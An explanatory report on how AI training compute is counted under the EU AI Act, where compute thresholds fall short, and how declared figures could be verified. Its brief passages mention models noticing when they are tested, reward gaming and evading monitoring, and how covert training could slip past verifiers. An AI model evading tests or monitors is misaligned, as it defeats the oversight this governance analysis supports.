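Developers have trained mostly on shorter texts. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if training moves mainly to texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

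For mixture-of-experts models, P should include only the parameters that each token uses.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed the chips achieved on average. If the developer uses several types of chip, H is the weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

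Suppose Model M's developer used 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The annex takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation for 53 days, or 4.58 million seconds:

10,000 × (4.58 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the result from the architecture.

N and L should be in the company's records, and H is on the manufacturer's data sheet. U is the hardest to determine, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues report typical utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. For Model M's 53 days, 20 per cent would give 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, while 60 per cent would give 2.7 × 10²⁵. The annex uses 50 per cent in both of its hardware examples, which is good enough to illustrate a formula, but a provider near the threshold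 would need to measure its utilisation.

The hardware method works for any training technique, provided the developer controls the chips, but it also counts work the annex excludes. If the same chips ran evaluations overnight, or repeated some training after a crash, the developer has to subtract that work. Erben and colleagues point out that a chip's utilisation log doesn't separate programs running side by side. The architecture method can calculate the compute for each stage of training separately, but only if somebody knows the size of every model involved and how many tokens it processed.

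Providers can also use either formula with planned values before training starts, which matters because the duty to notify the Commission begins when a provider learns that its model *will* exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, a developer planning a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens could calculate from those figures that it will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can typically be certain enough of this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run.

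### Why the chips may perform 8PD when the rule counts 6PD

The two methods can disagree even when every input is correct. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard them and recalculate them during the backward pass.

Recomputing every activation adds a second forward pass, or another 2PD. The chips then perform 2PD + 2PD + 4PD = 8PD, a third more than the formula gives. For Model M, that is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10²⁵. The European Commission excludes recomputed activations, so the developer should declare the smaller number.

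The right value for U also depends on which operations count. If the chips perform 8PD operations at 40 per cent of their peak speed, training takes about 70 days instead of 53. Only three-quarters of those operations count, so U should be 30 per cent. A developer that enters 40 per cent will overstate its compute by a third. This could matter near the threshold, where a run that should count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would come out at 1.2 × 10²⁵.

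### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, called *rollouts*, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Producing rollouts requires only forward passes, like generating synthetic data. The annex doesn't mention rollouts, but they contribute to the model's capabilities and are usually private, so the general rule covers all of them, successful or not.

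Suppose Model M generates 1 trillion tokens of rollouts and its developer trains it on all of them. Generating them takes 2PD, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and training on them takes 6PD, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer trains on only the best tenth, training compute falls to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but generation compute stays the same and makes up more than three-quarters of the total.

Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on the move took only 10¹¹, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. They would include the search because the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less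 useful for training a different model.

The annex excludes the compute used to train the reward model that scores the attempts. The compute used to score a trillion tokens with that model isn't on the list of exclusions, so it appears to count under the general rule.

The amount of compute that post-training adds depends on the developer. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while training the original model took 4 × 10²⁵, about 80,000 times as much. They put fine-tuning for Llama 3 at about 1 per cent of pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Few other companies have published such figures, and Erben and colleagues say they have little insight into how reinforcement learning for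 reasoning works in practice.

### A student trained on a teacher's outputs

Distillation is the biggest gap in the annex. For example, a student model with 20 billion parameters could train on 15 trillion private tokens, all generated by Model M.

| Compute | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student (6PD) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Running Model M to write the tokens (2PD) | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
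| Training Model M | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

The student's total is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would more than triple it. If the developer published the 15 trillion tokens, the total would drop to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos warned about this kind of reuse several months before the Commission published the annex. They estimated that building on an existing model could cut training compute by up to about tenfold, and proposed that regulators account for the saving. With a tenfold saving, the student's own 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to 1.8 × 10²⁵.

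If all of Model M's compute counted toward its student's total, the law would presume that a student with only 1 billion parameters posed systemic risk, even if it could do very little. The Commission can still designate a capable student as a systemic risk without relying on the compute figure.

Pistillo and Villalobos also worried about "model expansion", in which a developer enlarges a finished model and continues training it. The annex handles this better, because it counts the compute used to train the original weights, which the new model starts from. But it does not add back the compute that expansion saves, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at between 20 and 76 per cent.

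### Fine-tuning by another company

If Model M's developer fine-tunes it on another trillion tokens, the extra 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts toward the model's total, but a customer who does the same will normally have no obligations to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Even then, it only has to document the changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

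One-third of 1.8 × 10²⁵ is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would let the customer fine-tune all of Model M's parameters on up to 5 trillion tokens. The customer could use more tokens by freezing most of the parameters. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the backward pass doesn't calculate how to change it. With nearly all the parameters frozen, the limit would be about 7.5 trillion tokens.

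Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines provide fixed fallback thresholds for customers that don't know how much compute went into the original model. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A customer that doesn't know Model M's figure would therefore reach the threshold after about 2.8 trillion tokens, well before a customer that knows it.

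California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The current state laws have no such minimum. They count the compute a developer uses to modify "a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model must include the original training run in its own total.

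### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and halving the length typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The European Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision.

If Model M's developer had used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers at the same 40 per cent utilisation, training would have taken about 26 days instead of 53, but the count would still be 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To get this count, H must be the peak speed for the format the chips used. A developer that entered the 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOP/s for a 26-day run in 8-bit would get 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the correct figure and below the threshold. When chips run a mixture of formats that the developer can't separate, Erben and colleagues recommend using the speed of the shortest format, which may overstate the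 total.

A good argument for counting operations equally at any precision is that a discount for low precision would let developers declare less compute for nearly the same model. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations.

Very low precision is harder to count. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each weight as a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the formula from 6PD to 0.16PD. But they base the 0.16 on the energy the operations use, while the legal thresholds are set in number of operations. Removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would only halve that number.

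It is also unclear whether the EU would count such operations if they used integers, because the AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations and the annex mentions only floating-point precision. The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to integers wouldn't lower a developer's count under them.

### The 30 per cent margin

Providers must report an estimate of training compute that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin because exact figures are hard to get, especially before training ends. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

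Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With a 30 per cent margin of error, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The top of that range is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the provider could have followed the rule honestly and still have a model that should have triggered a notification.

Because of the same uncertainty, a declared figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ doesn't alone establish whether the model is above or below the threshold. The threshold remains 10²⁵, and a provider that later finds it has exceeded the threshold must still notify the Commission.

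Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure rather than the true one, a provider can report up to 23 per cent below the true value or up to 43 per cent above it.

The choice of method can matter more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared hardware and architecture estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though the gap varied widely. A provider that calculated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its hardware logs might get 7.9 × 10²⁴ from the architecture formula. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the average. The Commission asks for only one, but a provider that calculated both and reported the lower would find it hard to defend that figure as its best judgement.

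Model M is far enough above the threshold for none of this to change its status. Ordinary fine-tuning, at about 1 per cent of pre-training, wouldn't alter the total when rounded to two figures. The developer can fill in the top row of the record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative, under the European Commission's July 2025 annex; architecture method; within 30 per cent |

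The true value should then lie between about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

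## What a training-compute figure shows about a model, and what it does not

Model M took 1.9 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The case for inferring risk from training compute has four premises: more training compute makes a model more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, the developer knows the figure before release, and few developers train models this large. The first premise has weakened the most since 2023, when the thresholds were set.

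### More compute makes models more capable

The evidence comes from regularities called scaling laws. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls reliably as developers add compute and data. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether bigger models are always better and whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in risk.

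In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pre-training loss of their own models, which laboratories rarely do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, weighed loss as a basis for limits on AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared it with scores on his company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT Home gave the figures for OpenAI's models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

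| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's capability without changing its pre-training loss.

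In early 2025, when laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their largest pre-training runs, Caputo warned that laws built on pre-training would stop working if pre-training stopped driving progress. OpenAI's data fit that account up to late 2025. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the data show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

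These objections apply more strongly to a threshold that counts only pre-training compute than to the EU's, which also counts reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning included, o3's total training compute may have been well above GPT-4o's.

### More capable models are more dangerous

Many useful skills can also be used for harm. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that building a software exploit is coding aimed at someone else's system, so a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking too.

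California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the main objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". Risk does not necessarily rise with compute. Kaplan reported that Anthropic's larger recent models scored lower on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautioned that models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

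Even if larger models behave better, a criminal who gets past their safeguards has a more capable tool. Training compute is therefore better evidence of how much harm a model could do than of how likely that harm is.

### The developer knows the figure before release

A developer can estimate training compute from its plans, before there is a model to test for capabilities. Erben and colleagues considered compute the best proxy available before deployment for a model's potential capabilities, and judged that other measures were worse at meeting a regulator's criteria.

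Laboratories usually keep a model's training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A LessWrong commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, but now thought several of them were below 10²⁶. An error of that size would put a model on the wrong side of the American state thresholds, which is a good reason to require developers to declare the figure.

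### Few developers train models this large

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to be above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and none was known to be above 10²⁶. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. A mid-2026 legal briefing put only a handful above 10²⁶. Both later figures are rough because counts depend heavily on outside estimates, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of these were too high.

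Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The number of companies training them should grow more slowly, because a large developer trains several models. For example, all four recent models in Kaplan's misalignment comparison are Anthropic's. But a regulator with enough staff to examine 20 models closely could not examine 300 as closely.

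### Better algorithms need less compute

Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is the strongest recent evidence against a fixed threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some had used much less compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

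McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. Suppose a new training method gives the same capability with a third of the compute. A model that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 8 × 10²⁵. That is below 10²⁶, so the laws of California, New York and Illinois would no longer cover the model, although it would be no less dangerous. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ figure alone had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation.

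He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. The nonprofit METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

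Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that efficiency weakens thresholds at both ends of the industry. Start-ups, universities and most Chinese companies have to use less compute because they have few chips, and larger developers can use less to avoid regulation.

The usual reply is that large developers can apply the same algorithmic improvements on bigger clusters, so the largest training runs should still produce the most capable models. Erben and colleagues therefore advise using a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to track a fixed level of capability. I don't think this reply works for treaties that ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Such a ban has to keep a particular level of danger out of reach, and each algorithmic improvement lowers the compute needed to reach it.

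Training compute is an imperfect measure even for ranking models by capability. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, two models released in the same month with the same declared FLOP could differ noticeably in capability, and a regulator could not tell from the declarations which was more capable.

### Inference can substitute for training

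A developer can also make a model perform better by letting it compute for longer on each task, for example by writing out more reasoning or making many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. His rule of thumb is that ten times more inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

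effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference, which is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. This is equivalent to adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same rule, Model M with 100 times the normal inference would perform like a model trained with about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the American state thresholds, but its declared training compute would still be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

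Pistillo and Villalobos give similar estimates: using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They warn that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure the trade-off.

Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau where more inference doesn't help, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Extra inference helps most on problems with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time, but it is expensive. A 1,000-token answer from Model M takes about one second on an H100 chip at 40 per cent utilisation. At 10,000 times the compute, it would take nearly three hours. A service giving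 a million such answers a day would need more than 100,000 chips, though an attacker who needed only a few very good answers could afford them.

Laboratories can instead use the extra inference during training, by having a model generate data for its successor. The EU's cumulative count includes much of that compute, so inference during training is less of a problem for the EU threshold than inference after release. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice all omitted inference.

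### Distillation passes capability on cheaply

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving in training compute of up to tenfold, and competition between American and Chinese laboratories provides further evidence of such savings. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by IFP, a think tank, which found that the leading American laboratories had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should have given the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimated that distillation recovered about 6.5 months of it. If capability rises steadily with each doubling of compute, half the lead corresponds to a fourfold difference in compute. IFP had little direct evidence to calibrate its estimate of distillation's effect.

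A company can also distil its own models, using a larger "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it unreleased while using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The EU's counting rules exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total.

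Laboratories are trying to make it harder for outsiders to distil their models, mainly by hiding the models' full reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding ability is hard to protect because a developer who uses a model to edit files and run tests can see every action it takes.

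Defenders of thresholds can reply that someone still has to train the teacher model. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held new models back for six more months of testing, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Rules for the largest models can therefore slow their imitators, but they place no duties on whoever releases the student model.

### A fixed number goes out of date

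Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest model would be a tenth of what the largest models used about 17 months later. Even if growth has since slowed, as Ord believes, a fixed threshold will continue to capture models that are no longer at the frontier.

A regulator that wants to examine only the few most advanced models should raise the compute threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to examine every model above a certain level of danger should lower it as algorithms improve. Much of the disagreement about the right number is about which of these purposes the threshold should serve.

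The AI Act tends to target the most advanced models, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed theirs. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new Act. Experts and EU governments are pressing it to do so, which Bertuzzi describes as an early test of whether the rules can keep up with the market while remaining predictable. They complain that the figure is outdated, with tens of models about to pass it, so they presumably want a higher one.

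### The American dispute over 10²⁵

In the United States, Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October to the bill Anthropic had drafted. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. He also argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs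 more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reports both arguments.

Misjudging who is at the frontier would matter much more under the rules Amodei has outlined than under a law that requires only a published report. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises his outline, which includes independent safety testing, evaluators working inside companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

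Anthropic's framework answers part of the objection because its revenue and spending tests would exempt a small start-up that trained Model M. Sacks's point about what would "eventually" happen still partly holds, since successful start-ups grow and fixed dollar amounts also go out of date.

McCandlish's disclosure weakens the claim that 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the frontier. If most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold near 10²⁷ would not cover them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that burden its competitors, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect his own company more than most others.

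Others defend thresholds as protection for small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Newsom's veto, calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. A start-up that has used 10²³ FLOP can show with a short calculation that a rule with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold doesn't apply to it. If the rule depended on dangerous capabilities alone, the start-up might have to pay for tests to find out whether it was covered.

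### Proposed repairs

**Periodic revision** of the threshold is the simplest fix, and Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews. It deals with growth in the largest training runs, provided the regulator can raise or lower the threshold as the evidence requires. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond to Anthropic's disclosure by extending the rules to smaller training runs. Frequent revision also makes it harder for developers to know which rules will apply to a model they are planning.

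Revenue and spending tests place compliance costs on companies that can afford them, but provide no information about the model. A small company that cheaply distils a powerful model could fall below both the compute and financial thresholds, so adding a financial test widens the gap in coverage.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold would address Ord's objection, and Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take it into account. Ord sees a serious difficulty, because the same weights would be above the threshold for a customer who buys a lot of inference and below it for one who buys little. He suggests instead that a rule cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and gives a less clear boundary. Because reasoning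 models are now common, the rule might end up covering most new models above the lower figure.

Capability triggers come closest to what regulators care about. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could seek to block a model that might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department. The draft still uses compute and company size to determine which models the evaluators examine.

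OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories base common limits on pre-training loss. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it would identify an efficient model that a FLOP count misses. But a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure. They might also respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He would combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

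Ansari concludes that regulators can use training compute to identify potentially capable models, but not to govern what happens after training. The objections do not refute this narrower claim. Compute is easy to calculate, available early and good enough to separate Model M from the many models trained with a thousandth as much. As a first filter, it will miss some efficient or distilled models, so a regulator also needs a way to cover those, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. Model M's recorded figure of 1.9 × 10²⁵ is a good reason for a regulator to ask for test results, but the regulator cannot use it to predict them.

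## How a declared compute figure could be checked

Model M's developer has declared 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier would want to know whether Model M's training used that amount, and whether the developer did other training it didn't declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems that need different evidence.

Checking a declared training run is easier than ruling out undeclared ones because the developer can give the verifier logs, training data and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can then repeat a few steps of the run to see whether the results match. To rule out undeclared training, which comes with no such records, the verifier has to account for every large group of chips the developer could have used, including any in data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

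Suppose the developer trains Model M exactly as its logs describe, then copies the weights to a second data centre and continues training for another 10²⁵ FLOP. Every entry in the logs would be true, but the declared total would be about a third too low.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is a way to look for undeclared training at a known data centre. The verifier calculates how much work the chips could have done, subtracts the declared work, and checks whether the remainder is large enough to matter.

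Suppose Model M's developer has 10,000 H100 chips and the verifier examines a period of 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, one chip-day is worth about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the data centre could have done about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator accounts for most of it:

| Use | FLOP | Chip-days at 40 per cent of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Model M | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 527,000 |
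| Generating synthetic data | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 35,000 |
| Answering customers | 5 × 10²⁴ | 146,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 0 | 45,000 |
| Unexplained | up to 5 × 10²⁴ | 147,000 |

The unexplained time is enough to train another model with more than a quarter of Model M's pre-training compute. That much compute is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but five times the treaty limit Scher and colleagues propose. The verifier also has to check that the 45,000 chip-days reported as idle were idle, because secret training in that time could have used another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

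The gap may have an innocent explanation. If the chips recomputed activations to save memory, pre-training could have taken up to 176,000 more chip-days, which is more than the gap. The EU's counting rules exclude those operations, so an honest developer would not have declared them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. For the accounting to work, the operator has to declare all the operations its chips performed as well as the figure that counts towards the legal threshold.

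The result also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 33 per cent instead of 40, the declared work would have filled all the available time, leaving no gap. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, report that training jobs on a set of Nvidia's own clusters averaged only about 20 per cent over two weeks. A verifier who assumed 40 per cent there would conclude that half the capacity was unaccounted for. Predicting the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

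*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates compute accounting as moderately feasible and less than a year from readiness. But the method covers only chips the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, too little to distinguish it from other industrial users, and an operator could generate its own power to avoid showing up on the grid. Finding such a site requires other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory.

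### Billing records and workload classifiers

Cloud companies already record how many chips of each type a customer rents, and for how long. A bill for Model M's pre-training would show 10,000 H100s for 53 days, or 12.7 million chip-hours. At their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could have performed 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the bill gives an upper limit of about two and a half times the true figure. For a closer estimate, the verifier needs the utilisation, which isn't on the bill.

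The verifier also has to trust the cloud company. Ansari points out that these records don't cover developers that own their chips, and that nobody combines the records of different cloud companies. A developer could therefore split a run between two companies, and neither would have a record of the total compute.

A bill doesn't show what the chips were doing either. Workload classifiers are programs that try to work this out from measurements such as power use and network traffic, usually to distinguish training from inference. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 per cent across ten model architectures when the operator cooperated.

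In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier for detecting training on a much wider range of work. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, in 1,404 runs totalling about 117 chip-hours. Once a second, they logged nine readings that the chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. The classifier was correct 98.2 per cent of the time and mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, a single check of 10,000 chips all doing inference would produce about 300 false alarms.

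Accuracy falls when an operator deliberately disguises training as something else. The operator also controls the software that reports the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent the operator from falsifying them.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that assumption. The dataset behind *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) contains 930 five-second recordings of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip as it ran ordinary workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the resulting classifier was 97 per cent accurate on families of models absent from its training data.

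Kimpson's detector learned the electrical pattern of the work that the operator had declared, rather than the pattern of training, and flagged anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This method depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. The test was also small. It used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Model M.

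These classifiers support compute accounting by showing whether chips that the operator lists as idle or serving customers are being used for training, but they do not count FLOP.

### Power meters

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies, so a power meter reading alone can't establish how many operations a chip performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip. The most energy-intensive 32-bit arithmetic used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while the least energy-intensive 8-bit arithmetic used 0.79, about 25 times less.

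They then calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of all the work the chip could have done in the declared number format. They assumed a perfect meter and a verifier who had confirmed that the declared work ran in that format. The result was 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. This is a worst case that may not be achievable, but in an experiment they hid 0.41.

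More information reduces the limit:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy as the transformer layers they measured | 0.071 |
| That the chip was already loaded with work, which narrows its possible idle power | 0.059 |

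Each row also includes the conditions in the rows above it. Repeating the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no deployable method can establish yet.

Even the lowest figure allows a lot of hidden computing at scale. The 10,000 H100s in the accounting example have a theoretical peak of 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. If 0.059 applied to them too, about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be hidden from the meter, nearly as much as the gap in the accounts. This is only a rough guide, because the measurements come from single A100 chips and Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole data centre.

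Power meters are more useful for detecting training than for measuring it. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as its speed drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the detector identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

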